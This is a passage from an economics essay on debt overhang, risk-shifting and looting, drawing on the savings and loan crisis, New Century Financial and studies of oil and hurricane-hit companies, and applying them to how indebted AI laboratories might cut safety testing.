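Favara, Morellec and colleagues (2014), in *Debt Renegotiation and Investment Decisions Across Countries*, built a model along these lines and tested it on 19,466 firms in 41 countries. Among firms with more than a 50 per cent probability of default, those in countries where the law made debt renegotiation most likely invested about 20 per cent more, relative to their capital, than otherwise identical firms where it was least likely. Distressed firms also took about 12 per cent less risk where the law favoured renegotiation,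 judging by how much their earnings varied. Countries differ in many ways besides their bankruptcy laws, but the results were almost identical when Favara and colleagues matched similar firms across countries. The investment result also held for firms that had no trouble raising money, which suggests a shortage of funds does not explain it.

This does not settle what the law should be. *Absolute Priority Rule and Firm Investment*, a law review article, argues that letting owners keep something before lenders collect in full makes underinvestment worse. Favara and colleagues studied firms already in trouble and acknowledge that the same rules may affect healthy firms differently.

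### No debt and no cash

A financing constraint leads to the same cut for a different reason. Suppose a firm has the same assets and safety programme but no debt. Its owners would receive the whole $15 million benefit, so they want to fund the programme. But they have no more money to put in, and the firm needs its last $10 million for wages. If it misses the payroll, its staff will leave and the owners will lose much more than $15 million, so the firm drops the programme.

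Outside investors may not fund the programme, even though it is worth more than it costs, partly because they know less about the firm than its managers do. Investors who can't tell a good programme from a useless one will offer poor terms for both. *The Capital Structure Puzzle* (Myers, 1984) uses this difference in knowledge to explain why firms prefer to spend their own cash before raising money from outside.

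Poor financing terms most discourage spending with late returns. Suppose the programme costs $10 million now and returns $15 million after three years, while a new product feature costs the same and returns $14 million after six months. If investors want 10 per cent a year, the programme's return is worth about $11.3 million today and the feature's about $13.3 million, so the firm should pay for both. At 30 per cent a year, the feature's return is still worth $12.3 million, but the programme's is worth only $6.8 million, so the firm drops the programme and keeps the feature.

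Owners near default will refuse even spending that pays off next month if the payoff goes to the lenders, so debt overhang does not favour quick returns in this way. Extra cash would not change their decision, whereas another $10 million would let the debt-free firm run its programme.

It can be hard to tell from outside which problem a firm has. An indebted ski hotel may do badly because there was little snow, or because its owners have stopped trying to improve a business whose gains will go to the bank. In *Snow and Leverage*, Giroud, Mueller and colleagues (2012) tried to separate these causes by studying heavily indebted Austrian ski hotels that were restructuring their debts. They used records of unusually good or bad snow to help identify which hotels had been unlucky. They found that reducing a debt overhang significantly improved a hotel's operating performance. This supports Myers's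 theory, but it doesn't show how a hotel without debt would behave when its cash ran low.

Many firms in distress have both problems. Myers describes a firm that borrows a moderate amount and then loses money until it has little cash left. Saving it may be worthwhile, but shareholders would have to provide the money, and the losses have made the debt so risky that much of the benefit would go to the lenders.

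### Why safety is easy to cut

Safety spending is an obvious thing to cut when money is short, because its return is an accident that does not happen. Suppose a test costs $8 million a year and removes a 2 per cent yearly chance of an accident that would cost the firm $500 million. The test saves an average of $10 million a year in accident costs. If the firm drops it, the firm still has a 90 per cent chance of going five years without an accident, and during that time its accounts will show only the savings. A firm with one year of cash left has a 98 per cent chance of getting through that year without an accident if it drops the test.

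The firm may even look better managed after the cut. Phillips and Sertsios describe an objection by Dionne and colleagues to a study that measured airlines' financial health by their profit margins. The objection is that an airline spending too little on safety can have a higher margin for as long as it avoids accidents.

Outsiders often cannot see the cut either. Customers can judge whether a new AI model writes good code, but they can't tell whether its developer spent two weeks or two months looking for dangerous abilities. Investors have much the same difficulty, so developers have trouble raising money by promising more thorough tests.

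How quickly a measure saves or raises money also matters. A developer that has agreed to pay for a fixed amount of computing capacity, used or not, cannot save money this month by using less. It can still cancel a contract with outside testers, leave posts unfilled or release a model early.

A firm short of money has good reason to protect the kinds of safety that customers notice. A bank that uses an AI model, for example, will soon complain if the model reveals its clients' details. *Competition and Product Quality in the Supermarket Industry* (Matsa 2011) similarly found that competition from Wal-Mart reduced stock shortages, its measure of quality, by about a third at American supermarkets, apparently because customers could easily switch to another shop. But *Running on Empty?* (Matsa 2011), another study of supermarkets, found that even visible quality may suffer when debts are heavy.

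### Reputation and a shorter horizon

Customers discover the quality of many products only after buying them. *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality* (Maksimovic and Titman, 1991) examines how debt affects a firm's incentive to maintain the quality of such products. As Phillips and Sertsios explain the argument, the firm can earn more by secretly cutting quality, but it loses sales once customers find out. It therefore maintains quality only while those future sales are worth more to it than the immediate saving.

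Distress makes the future sales worth less to the owners, because they may not own the firm by then. If the firm defaults, the lenders bear the loss of its reputation. A simplified version of the argument shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a good reputation brings in R of extra profit each year, starting next year. Investors want a yearly return of r, and each year there is a probability p that the firm defaults and the owners lose it. The reputation is then worth

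R(1 − p)/(r + p)

to the owners. Suppose R is $5 million, r is 10 per cent and a secret cut in quality would save $30 million before customers noticed. If there is no risk of default, the reputation is worth $50 million and the firm keeps its quality high. At a 5 per cent yearly risk it is worth about $32 million, which is still just enough. At 10 per cent it is worth $22.5 million, so the owners prefer the cut. The change comes at a yearly risk of about 6 per cent, well before default is likely.

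Phillips and Sertsios compare the cut to "an involuntary loan from consumers". Customers pay for high quality but receive something worse, and the firm keeps the difference when it most needs cash. The owners hope that business will improve before customers notice, so that the firm survives and can rebuild its reputation. They are partly gambling, even though the firm has not started any risky project.

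Maksimovic and Titman found that debt may instead strengthen a firm's promise of high quality if its assets would sell for a lot after it closed. A plausible reason is that the owners of a debt-free firm could ruin its reputation, sell its buildings and keep the money. If the firm has large debts, its lenders get that money, so the owners depend more on staying in business. This would offer little reassurance about an AI developer that rents most of its computers and has few other assets to sell.

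Bankruptcy can lead a firm to plan further ahead again. Phillips and Sertsios argue that lenders in Chapter 11 often expect to become the new owners, and that managers have to convince a judge that the firm has a future, so both have reason to treat customers well. Phillips and Sertsios therefore predicted that quality would fall as default approached and recover somewhat in bankruptcy, and they found this pattern at US airlines.

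The reputation argument is weaker for safety measures that nobody can observe. In the example, suppose the firm makes the cut and customers have only a one in five chance of discovering it. Even a firm under no financial pressure would then make the cut, because it would save $30 million against an expected loss of $10 million. Reputation does even less to protect people who are not customers, since they have no purchases to withdraw.

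### More on training, less on testing

Risk-shifting and debt overhang seem to contradict each other. Risk-shifting predicts that owners near default will spend too much on long shots, while overhang predicts that they will spend too little on everything. Myers showed how the two fit together. He asked how much of the benefit of an extra dollar of spending goes to the lenders. Let f be the value of the debt, which depends on the value of the firm, V, and on σ², the variance of that value. The amount that goes to the lenders is then

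Z = (∂f/∂V)(dV/dI) + (∂f/∂σ²)(dσ²/dI).

The first term, the ordinary overhang, is positive for spending that adds value, because a more valuable firm is more likely to repay its debt. The second term depends on how the spending changes risk. More risk makes debt less valuable, so spending that reduces risk benefits the lenders further, and the owners have even less reason to pay for it. Spending that adds enough risk makes Z negative, which is risk-shifting.

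Suppose the firm with $100 million of debt is an AI laboratory, and its owners are considering four ways to spend $10 million. The gains below are averages, in millions of dollars, after subtracting the cost.

| Spending | Bad outcome | Good outcome | Whole firm's gain | Lenders' gain | Owners' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | 90 | 140 | 5 | 15 | −10 |
| Better customer support | 75 | 155 | 5 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
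| Sound training run | 60 | 170 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Reckless training run | 40 | 176 | −2 | −10 | 8 |

Owners without debt would pay for testing, customer support and the other training run, but reject the reckless one. With $100 million of debt, they refuse to fund testing and customer support, and they prefer the reckless training run to the other. Both predictions therefore hold in the same laboratory. It spends too little on testing, which helps when things go badly, and too much on training that pays off only when things go well.

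The laboratory may not need new money to do this, because it can move chips and researchers from testing to training. Its total spending would not change, so an outsider who looked only at the total would see nothing wrong.

The result depends on which outcomes testing improves. If the safety programme also raised the value of the good outcome by more than $20 million, for example by preventing an accident that would drive away a successful product's customers, the owners would gain more than the programme's $10 million cost and would fund it despite the debt. Overhang mainly threatens safety work that makes failure less costly, and is less of a threat to work that protects a success.

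A laboratory that was short of cash but had no debt would probably make different cuts. It would have the same reason to shorten its tests, but it would also put off a training run that would earn nothing for two years. It would be more likely to release models it had already trained.

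## Evidence from failing banks and savings institutions

The phrase "gambling for resurrection" is best known from the American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, of the 1980s. Thrifts took deposits from savers and lent most of the money to home buyers. Their mortgages ran for many years at fixed interest rates, but depositors could withdraw their money at short notice if a thrift paid too little interest.

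### How the thrifts became insolvent

Suppose a savings institution, or thrift, has $100 million of mortgages paying 8 per cent, funded by $100 million of deposits on which it pays 6 per cent. It earns $2 million a year before expenses. If market rates rise until it must pay depositors 11 per cent, it loses $3 million a year, because it cannot charge more on loans it has already made. Selling the mortgages would not help, because buyers who could earn more elsewhere would pay less than $100 million for them. *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, gives the example of a $100,000 mortgage at 8 per cent that might be worth only $80,000 after such a rise, while the thrift would still owe its depositors $100,000.

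Interest rates reached historic highs in the early 1980s. The savings and loan industry made a profit of $0.8 billion in 1980 and lost more than $4 billion in each of the next two years. These figures understated the losses because the accounts kept old mortgages at face value. Akerlof and Romer (1993) report in *Looting* that, at market prices, the industry's liabilities exceeded its assets by more than $100 billion. They take the figure from Edward Kane's *The S&L Insurance Mess* (1989) and a book by Lawrence White.

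The table gives the FDIC's yearly figures, with amounts in billions of dollars. It counts a thrift as insolvent if its debts exceeded the book value of its tangible assets. The insurance fund is the separate federal fund that then covered thrifts.

| Year | Insolvent thrifts | Their assets | Insurance fund's reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 43 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| 1982 | 415 | 220.0 | 6.3 |
| 1985 | 705 | 358.3 | 4.6 |
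| 1987 | 672 | 353.8 | −13.7 |
| 1988 | 508 | 297.3 | −75.0 |

### Why they stayed open

A national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, roughly four times what their deposit insurance fund had. Many officials also thought the insolvencies existed only on paper, since the thrifts' old mortgages would regain value if interest rates fell. Regulators therefore let insolvent thrifts stay open, a policy known as forbearance.

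Regulators also changed the rules so that fewer thrifts would look insolvent. They cut the minimum net worth from 5 per cent of insured deposits to 4 per cent in November 1980 and 3 per cent in January 1982. A thrift that sold a mortgage at a loss could spread the loss over ten years. A thrift that took over an insolvent one could record the shortfall as an asset called goodwill and write it off over up to forty years. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up two-thirds of the industry's official capital.

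The officials were partly right about interest rates, which fell sharply and returned many traditional thrifts to profit in 1983. But insolvent thrifts still held 35 per cent of the industry's assets.

Most firms in that condition would have run out of lenders, but the thrifts did not, because the federal government insured their deposits, up to $40,000 an account at first and $100,000 from 1980. Insured depositors had little reason to ask whether a thrift was sound. Congress also removed the limits on deposit interest rates, so a thrift could attract money from anywhere in the country by paying slightly more than its rivals. More than $120 billion of new money flowed into thrifts in 1983 and 1984.

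Akerlof and Romer report that Kane compared the thrifts' behaviour to a Ponzi scheme, in which money from new investors pays off earlier ones. The comparison fits a thrift whose mortgages earned less than its deposits cost. Such a thrift could cover the difference with new deposits, but it would owe more interest the following year.

Deposit rates are fairly direct evidence of how distress changed thrifts' behaviour. The FDIC cites a study by Brewer and Mondschean, covering 1987 to 1991, which found that thrifts with less capital paid higher interest, even on fully insured deposits. Fear of losing money cannot easily explain why insured savers got more. Brewer and Mondschean concluded that insolvent thrifts had nothing to lose and bid up rates in a gamble for resurrection. But a thrift might also bid for deposits to pay its bills, so the rates are better evidence of how badly these thrifts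 wanted money than of what they did with it.

### Riskier lending and the bill

Laws passed in 1980 and 1982 let federally chartered thrifts lend much more freely to property developers, up to a project's full appraised value. Some states went further. Mortgage loans fell from 78 per cent of the industry's assets in 1981 to 56 per cent in 1986, while total assets grew by more than half between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985. Thrifts invested in casinos, ski resorts and windmill farms, but the FDIC thinks loans for property development probably caused most of the damage.

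Such loans suited an owner with little left to lose. A thrift that financed an entire office block and took a share in its ownership would make a large profit if property prices kept rising. If prices fell, the developer could often default without personal liability, and the insurance fund would have to repay the depositors.

The timing fits the theory but is weak evidence on its own. Thrifts gained new powers in the same years that many became insolvent, and solvent thrifts used those powers too. Nearly 500 new thrifts opened between 1980 and 1986, and they had no old losses to recover. Texas had the worst losses, but its oil-dependent economy also collapsed.

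Between 1986 and 1995, federal agencies closed or otherwise dealt with 1,043 failed thrifts, which held $519 billion in assets. Curry and Shibut, in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, put the final cost at $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion and the thrift industry the rest.

Comparing this total with the $25 billion estimate for early 1983 exaggerates the cost of waiting, because any debt grows with interest over ten years. To allow for this, Akerlof and Romer calculated what the cost would have been if all thrifts had done as well as those owned by their depositors. They arrived at just under $60 billion in 1993 terms, compared with the $140 billion actually spent by their count. By this estimate, more than half of the cost was avoidable.

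### Thrifts with and without shareholders

Depositors own a mutual thrift, while a stock thrift has separate shareholders who can profit if a gamble succeeds. Nobody in a mutual is well placed to profit this way, because the depositors are scattered and have little control, and the managers risk their jobs if the thrift fails.

Esty (1997), in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, used this difference to test for risk-shifting. He found that the profits of stock thrifts varied more than those of mutuals between 1982 and 1988. Mutuals that converted to stock ownership also put more money into risky assets, and their profits became more variable. In earlier work, which Akerlof and Romer cite, Esty found that 26.8 per cent of stock thrifts failed between 1983 and 1988, against 8.1 per cent of mutuals.

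A companion study, *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting in the savings and loan industry* (Esty, 1997), follows two thrifts that were similar before 1983. One adopted a riskier strategy only after it converted to stock ownership. It eventually failed, but its controlling shareholders had already received large payments.

Following the same thrift through a conversion is more convincing than comparing two groups that may have differed all along. But thrifts choose whether to convert, and people who already planned to take more risk had a good reason to convert. Esty's comparison also tests the effect of having shareholders rather than of distress. A better test of distress would be whether stock thrifts took more risk relative to mutuals as they came closer to failing.

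*Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust* (Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger, 2025) compares small stock and mutual thrifts through the housing boom of 2001–06 and the bust of 2007–13. It finds a similar gap twenty years later. Mutuals failed much less often during the bust, even after allowing for local economic shocks and other differences. Construction and land development loans were the only type of lending whose concentration predicted failure. Many of the loans that went bad probably dated from the boom, when few lenders were in trouble. If so, shareholders' appetite for risk does not depend entirely on their firm being in distress.

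### Gambling or looting

Akerlof and Romer argue that some thrift owners did not care whether their gambles paid off, because they meant the thrift to fail. They call this looting. In their model, V is the thrift's true value and M is the most its owners can take out of it. The owners do best by running the thrift well when M is less than V, but by taking M and letting the thrift default when M is greater than V.

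Suppose a thrift is worth $5 million, but lenient accounting lets its owners pay themselves $8 million. They gain $3 million by looting it. Once they decide to loot it, its losses no longer matter to them, so they might approve $50 million of worthless loans to make its accounts look good enough to allow the $8 million payment.

Development loans let thrifts report income before the borrower had paid anything. In one of the FDIC's examples, a developer wants $1 million for two years, at 12 per cent a year plus a 4 per cent fee. The thrift adds the $240,000 of interest and the $40,000 fee to the loan, making it $1.28 million. It then pays itself the $280,000 out of the loan and records that money as income. The loan can't go into default for two years, even if the building is worthless.

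Empire Savings and Loan in Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13 million in assets in 1981 to more than $300 million in 1983, and failed in March 1984. According to Akerlof and Romer, a group of developers and thrift owners traded land among themselves at rising prices, which a friendly appraiser could use to justify large loans. Empire eventually paid finder's fees to anyone who brought in a new "developer" with a clean enough financial statement.

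Gambling and looting should leave different traces.

| | Gambling | Looting |
|---|---|---|
| What the owners want | The thrift survives | They take out more than it is worth before it fails |
| The loans | Could pay off if conditions are good | Show high income now but could hardly ever pay off |
| Checks on borrowers, and running costs | Matter, because losses reduce the winnings | Hardly matter |
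| Money to the owners | Mostly after a success | Early, through dividends, salaries or hidden deals |

Akerlof and Romer point out that many failed thrifts did not keep proper loan records, verify applications or even make borrowers fill them in. Someone hoping to win a bet on property would have taken more care. They also put the total cost of the thrifts where investigators had the strongest evidence of fraud at $54 billion, which they call an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. That total may include some losses from the 1970s, and it leaves out several well-known cases.

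In comments published with the paper, two economists raised objections. Robert Hall noted that it covers inflated profits in much more detail than what the owners took home. Without evidence of those payments, he thought, the bad loans could equally show that managers had got carried away. Gregory Mankiw argued that looting and gambling go together, since an owner making a risky bet would be wise to take money out in case the bet failed. He also doubted that anyone could tell a hopeless loan from an unlucky one afterwards, since the Texas lenders might have looked brilliant if the price of oil had doubled in 1986 instead of halving.

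Mankiw's point makes it hard to divide the losses between the two accounts. The payments to shareholders in Esty's case study, for example, fit either one. The distinction matters for predicting how distress affects firms, because even the owners of a solvent thrift will loot it if M is greater than V. Losses from looting therefore do not show that financial trouble makes firms reckless.

### A mortgage lender that bet on house prices

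New Century Financial Corporation was the second-largest American lender of subprime mortgages, loans to people who do not meet conventional lenders' standards. It sold most of its loans to investors but began keeping some itself. The loans it kept and financed with one type of bond rose from none in 2002 to $11 billion in 2005, and its debt rose from 5 to 11 times its shareholders' capital. When the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in 2004, New Century's existing loans lost value relative to its debts.

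Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2010), in *Going for broke*, studied what New Century did next. They used a random fifth of its loan records, covering 739,688 applications since 1997, along with payment histories for some of the loans. In 2004 the company suddenly began issuing large numbers of interest-only loans. Borrowers at first paid only interest, and after about two years their payments jumped. Most would then need to refinance, which would be difficult unless house prices had kept rising. These loans were riskier than the company's standard loans and more sensitive to house prices. New Century also shifted its lending towards regions where returns moved closely with those on the loans it already owned.

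A lender in distress has good reason to add to the bet it has already made. Suppose a firm owes $90 million, and its old loans will be worth $100 million if house prices rise and $60 million if they fall, with equal chances. Its shares are worth $5 million. The firm can make a new bet that gains or loses $20 million. If the new bet wins when house prices rise, the firm will have either $120 million or $40 million, and its shares are worth $15 million. If it wins when house prices fall, the firm will have $80 million either way, and its shares are worth nothing. The two bets are equally risky on their own, but the owners want only the one that wins when house prices rise, which is when the firm could survive without it.

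This makes the regional shift the most telling result, because carelessness would not produce it. A healthy lender might also have moved to interest-only loans, since higher interest rates make low early payments more attractive to borrowers. Without a comparison lender that escaped the loss, one company's history cannot show which explanation is right. *The Risk-Shifting Hypothesis* (2012), a later version of the study, describes the evidence as consistent with risk-shifting.

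Black (2015), a former deputy director of the national commission on the thrift crisis, rejects their account. He calls New Century a classic accounting fraud and says that in 1984 investigators disproved the gambling explanation for thrifts. The records offer some support for each side. About a third of the applications lacked full documentation, which suggests indifference to loan quality, but that figure covers the whole period and does not show that standards changed in 2004. Landier and colleagues argue that the new loans served shareholders at the lenders' expense, whereas looting by executives would have destroyed the firm's value. Evidence of what insiders took out of the firm, and when, would better distinguish the two explanations.

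### Insured lenders and patient regulators

Mutual savings banks held similar assets to the thrifts and suffered from the same rise in interest rates, but their insurer, the FDIC, had the money to close failing banks and restricted the others. It spent about $7 billion on savings banks from 1981 to 1986. The thrifts had four times the assets, so Akerlof and Romer estimate that treating them the same way would have cost about $28 billion. The comparison is good evidence that supervision matters. It does not show how much of the thrifts' loss came from gambling, because, as Hall observed, closer supervision would also have reduced losses from incompetence.

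The thrifts' regulators also had reasons to delay closing them. Closing a thrift would have required money the regulators did not have and revealed a loss the government did not want to pay for. Examiners were poorly paid and too few, and the regulators' deposit insurance fund was insolvent by the end of 1986. In the discussion of Akerlof and Romer's paper, Black argued that this insolvency gave the people running the fund a strong incentive to take excessive risks too.

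Lenders may disregard a bank's risk of default even without a formal guarantee, if they expect a government rescue. Before Chile's financial crisis of 1982, foreign banks lent dollars to Chilean banks without charging extra for that risk, because they were confident that Chile's government would take over the debts. This confidence had much the same effect on them as insurance had on American savers. Akerlof and Romer report that Chilean banks' foreign debt rose tenfold between 1978 and 1982. Some firms borrowed dollars at about 20 per cent a year, lent pesos at about 50 per cent, and counted the difference as profit until the peso fell.

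New Century had no insured deposits, so lenders without a guarantee can also fail to stop a company from gambling. But its lenders had reason to watch it, and it went bankrupt in early 2007, less than three years after it changed its lending. Hundreds of insolvent thrifts stayed open and kept growing for much of a decade. An ordinary company that owes money to banks and bondholders has much less time before its lenders step in. The thrifts are a closer guide to companies whose lenders expect the government to cover their losses, which is why talk of a government backstop for AI companies matters.

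## Evidence from industrial companies and their finance chiefs

Industrial companies have no insured depositors, so they are a better guide than the thrifts to how an ordinary indebted company behaves near default. Economists who have studied them disagree about whether distressed companies take more risk or less.

It is hard to tell whether financial distress leads companies to take risks, risks lead them into distress, or something else causes both. *In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019) covers American companies from 1991 to 2011. The 40 per cent of companies most likely to default moved into riskier business over the next ten years, while the others hardly changed. But companies that had moved into riskier business also became more likely to default later. To separate these explanations, the more convincing studies rely on natural experiments, in which an outside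 event damages some companies' finances and spares others.

Aretz and colleagues also distinguish risk-shifting from taking more risk in general. Taking more risk counts as risk-shifting only if it hurts the lenders. A company that leaves a dying industry for a volatile but promising one takes more risk, but its lenders may welcome the move.

### Investment in uncertain times

In 2008, Eisdorfer compared how healthy and distressed companies react when the future becomes harder to predict. Greater uncertainty gives a healthy company a good reason to wait. Suppose a project costs $10 million and will be worth either $11 million or $13 million, with equal chances. Investing now gains $2 million on average, and waiting to learn the outcome gains no more. If the project will instead be worth either $8 million or $16 million, the average gain from investing now is still $2 million, but waiting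 raises it to $3 million because the company can drop the project if it turns out to be worth only $8 million.

The owners of a distressed company have less reason to delay investing, because the lenders may own the company by then. Uncertainty also helps them, because it gives the project a better chance of paying off the debt. According to Aretz and colleagues' summary of the results, healthy companies invested less when volatility rose across the market, while distressed companies invested more. The theory predicts this, but the evidence for risk-taking is indirect, because a company can invest more without choosing riskier projects.

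Pryshchepa, Aretz and Banerjee (2012), in *Can Creditors Restrict Managerial Investment Behavior in Distressed Firms?*, examined whether risk-shifting by distressed companies depended on whether lenders could see the distress. They measured a company's true condition by the number of years until it went bankrupt, and its apparent condition by Altman's Z-score, a formula that predicts bankruptcy from a company's accounts. Only companies that had hidden their trouble shifted risk, and their loan agreements often did not limit capital spending.

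The weakness of this evidence is that it relies on hindsight. A company that looked sound and went bankrupt three years later may have been hiding its trouble, but it may also have been sound until it took a risk that failed, in which case the risk caused the distress.

### A ruling about directors' duties

*Fiduciary Duties and Equity-Debtholder Conflicts* (Becker and Strömberg, 2012) uses a natural experiment that began with a dispute over the film studio MGM. Creditors forced MGM into bankruptcy within five months of a buyout that relied heavily on debt. The French bank Credit Lyonnais helped it recover and later used its rights under an agreement to replace the chief executive. The owners of MGM's main shareholder sued, partly because they thought the new chief executive favoured the lenders.

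Until then, lawyers generally understood that the directors of a solvent Delaware company owed duties to the company and its shareholders, and creditors could sue only after it became insolvent. In 1991 the Delaware judge, William Allen, sided with the chief executive. He held that when a company is "in the vicinity of insolvency", its directors owe their duty to the whole enterprise, not only to its shareholders. The ruling set a precedent only for companies incorporated in Delaware, which made up about 44 per cent of the 6,608 in Becker and Strömberg's data for that year.

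If directors had been taking risks for shareholders at the lenders' expense, the ruling should have made Delaware companies near default safer than similar companies elsewhere. Becker and Strömberg compared the two groups over the three years before and after the ruling. Among companies closer to default, profits, share returns and asset values (estimated with Merton's version of the option formula) became less volatile in Delaware relative to other states.

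These companies also raised their annual capital spending by about 0.48 per cent of assets, compared with an average of 6.4 per cent. Their new share issues rose by 0.89 per cent of assets. Both changes suggest that debt overhang had been holding back investment. Dividends and share buybacks did not change, although overhang theory predicts a fall. Becker and Strömberg suggest that covenants may already have been limiting these payouts.

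Shares in Delaware companies rose 0.61 per cent relative to those in companies from other states on the day of the news, and another 2.06 per cent over the next five days. The gains were concentrated among companies not close to default. This fits Jensen and Meckling's argument that owners bear the cost of lenders' distrust in advance, since those companies could now expect to borrow on better terms.

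The evidence on risk is less clear than the evidence on investment. Becker and Strömberg (2011) wrote in their working paper that the changes were confined to companies relatively close to default. But Aretz and colleagues point out that volatility also fell at healthy companies, which the ruling should hardly have affected, so something else may have been making Delaware companies less volatile at the time. Volatility also depends partly on luck, which makes it an imperfect measure of the risks directors chose to take.

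Rulings in 2004 and 2007 later took away creditors' right to sue directors for breach of duty. They left directors with a defence against shareholders who complain that the company should have gambled.

### Oil companies that explored less

Gilje (2015), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, used a more direct measure of risk. American oil and gas companies must report separately what they spend on exploratory wells, drilled to find new fields, and on development wells, drilled into known ones. The companies in his sample found nothing useful in 26.4 per cent of their 12,574 exploratory wells, compared with 4.3 per cent of their 88,277 development wells.

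The rewards from exploration were also very uneven. In 27 per cent of cases, a company's discoveries in a year were worth less than it spent on exploration, but in 13 per cent they were worth at least ten times what it spent. Drilling a well takes only one to a few months, so exploration seems ideal for an indebted company that wants a quick gamble on a large payoff.

Gilje followed 184 companies from 1997 to 2010. On average, they put 32 per cent of their capital spending into exploration, including purchases of unproven land. When a company's debt was in the top quarter of the sample, the share was about a fifth lower, at roughly 25 per cent. It was lower still in the year before a bankruptcy, although the sample includes only 16 bankruptcies.

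A company might borrow more because it already planned to explore less, so Gilje also studied two unexpected collapses in energy prices, in 1998 and 2008. At the start of 2008, futures contracts priced oil for that December at about $94 a barrel and gas at $9.00 per million British thermal units. The actual prices were about $41 for oil and $5.94 for gas, 56 and 34 per cent lower than expected. Two companies with the same debts could therefore fare very differently, depending on how much oil and how much gas each owned.

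Gilje compared the companies whose finances suffered most with others that had owed similar amounts beforehand. The estimated probability of default rose from 3 to 44 per cent in the harder-hit group and from 4 to 18 per cent in the comparison group. The harder-hit companies then cut exploration's share of their spending by about 24 percentage points relative to the others. Total investment was similar in the two groups afterwards, so the harder-hit companies had mostly changed what they drilled rather than how much they spent.

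Another possible explanation is that exploration became less attractive to companies whose fuel had lost value. Gilje checked other years when price changes reduced the value of companies' reserves and found no effect on the mix of wells.

A shortage of cash is harder to rule out. A discovery adds to a company's reserves within the year, but it earns nothing until the company develops the field. A development well in a field that already has pipelines should bring in money sooner. The cut in exploration could therefore reflect caution, pressure from a bank or a financing constraint. Whatever the reason, companies near default moved away from the riskier drilling that risk-shifting theory predicts they would favor.

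Gilje describes two earlier studies with similar findings. In 1998, Andrade and Kaplan examined 31 companies that had got into trouble after deals financed largely by debt. They found no sign of large or unusually risky investments or acquisitions. Such gambles would probably have appeared in the sample if they were common, though 31 companies are too few to rule out occasional ones.

In a 2009 study, Rauh examined how American companies invest their pension funds, which can hold shares or safer bonds. If a company fails and its pension fund is short of money, a federal insurer covers much of the gap, so the owners could gamble at the insurer's expense, much as the thrifts did. Rauh found that companies took less risk with their pension funds as their finances got worse.

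### Hurricanes and moderate distress

The main study by Aretz and colleagues, which used hurricanes as the outside event, may explain some of this disagreement. A company can't predict a hurricane early enough to change its business, since even five days ahead, about half of official forecasts miss the storm's position by more than 200 miles. Only about half of the companies with significant exposure to hurricanes insure against them.

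The sample excludes financial companies and utilities. It has 178 companies based in counties where a hurricane did substantial damage, and a much larger group from counties without such damage. Aretz and colleagues sorted the companies by their estimated chance of default in the year before the storm. They called the lowest 60 per cent healthy, the next 30 per cent ailing and the top 10 per cent distressed. On average, ailing companies had a 6 per cent chance of defaulting within a year, and distressed companies had a 53 per cent chance.

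Hurricanes hurt the companies they struck. These companies' average chance of default rose from 7.5 per cent in the month before a storm to 14.3 per cent nine months after it. Among the other companies, it rose from 6.3 to 8.3 per cent.

To measure risk, Aretz and colleagues treated each company as a collection of divisions. They gave each division the volatility of an industry, taken from the share prices of companies that do nothing else. For a company with two divisions, the volatility of the whole is

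σ = √(w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2w₁w₂ρσ₁σ₂),

where w₁ and w₂ are the divisions' shares of the company's assets, σ₁ and σ₂ are the volatilities of their industries, and ρ is the correlation between those industries. Suppose a company has half its assets in an industry with a volatility of 20 per cent and half in one with 40 per cent, and the correlation is 0.5. Its volatility is about 26.5 per cent. If it moves a twentieth of its assets from the safer division to the riskier one, this rises to about 27.6 per cent.

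The industry figures stay fixed over time, so the measure changes only when the company changes its mix of divisions. It therefore reflects managers' decisions better than the company's own share price does, but it can't detect a division that takes more risk within the same industry.

Ailing companies hit by a hurricane increased their risk by about 1.2 percentage points between the two years before it and the two years after. That was 0.92 points more than the increase at healthy companies that were also hit. Among companies that hurricanes missed, the ailing increased their risk by 0.04 points more than the healthy. The difference between these two gaps, 0.88 points, is the estimated effect of added distress. A change of 1.2 points was larger than at least 90 per cent of the changes in the sample.

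Distressed companies did not take more risk, and in some of the calculations they took less. To check how often chance alone would produce such results, Aretz and colleagues shuffled the hurricane label among the companies 10,000 times. The shuffled data gave a more extreme result than the real data in 3.3 per cent of the shuffles for ailing companies and 26.7 per cent for distressed ones. So there is good evidence that ailing companies took more risk, but little evidence that distressed companies became safer.

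The ailing companies changed their mix of industries mostly by closing divisions in safer ones. They did not hoard the cash or buy other companies. The industries they moved towards also had poorer growth prospects, judging by the market value of companies in them relative to the book value of their assets. The table shows the percentage of companies that failed between the third and tenth years after a storm, or over a matching period.

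| | Ailing companies | Distressed companies |
|---|---|---|
| No hurricane | 23 | 33 |
| Hurricane | 35 | 29 |

If storm damage alone had caused the extra failures, distressed companies should have suffered at least as much as ailing ones. Poor growth prospects and more failures both hurt lenders, so Aretz and colleagues conclude that the ailing companies shifted risk onto their lenders and did not merely take more of it. But hurricanes must have struck few distressed companies. If they struck a tenth of the 178, that is only about 18, and a few more failures among them would have changed the comparison.

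### Who had broken a covenant

Aretz and colleagues thought lenders might be restraining the distressed companies. About 52 per cent of distressed companies had broken a covenant in the two years before the hurricane, compared with 18 per cent of ailing ones. Among the ailing companies, those that had kept to their covenants increased their risk by about 1.0 percentage point after a hurricane, while those that had broken one reduced it by about 2.2 points.

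This comparison is also some evidence against another explanation, that companies needing cash for repairs sold whichever division buyers valued most, without meaning to gamble. Companies that had broken covenants presumably needed cash too, but their risk fell.

The covenant result probably rests on few companies. If the 178 companies that hurricanes struck had the same proportions as the whole sample, only about ten of them were ailing and had broken a covenant. Companies that break covenants may also differ from others in ways that affect how they respond to a storm. The result is more believable because Gilje found something similar in his sample of oil companies, where those with more and stricter covenants cut exploration the most.

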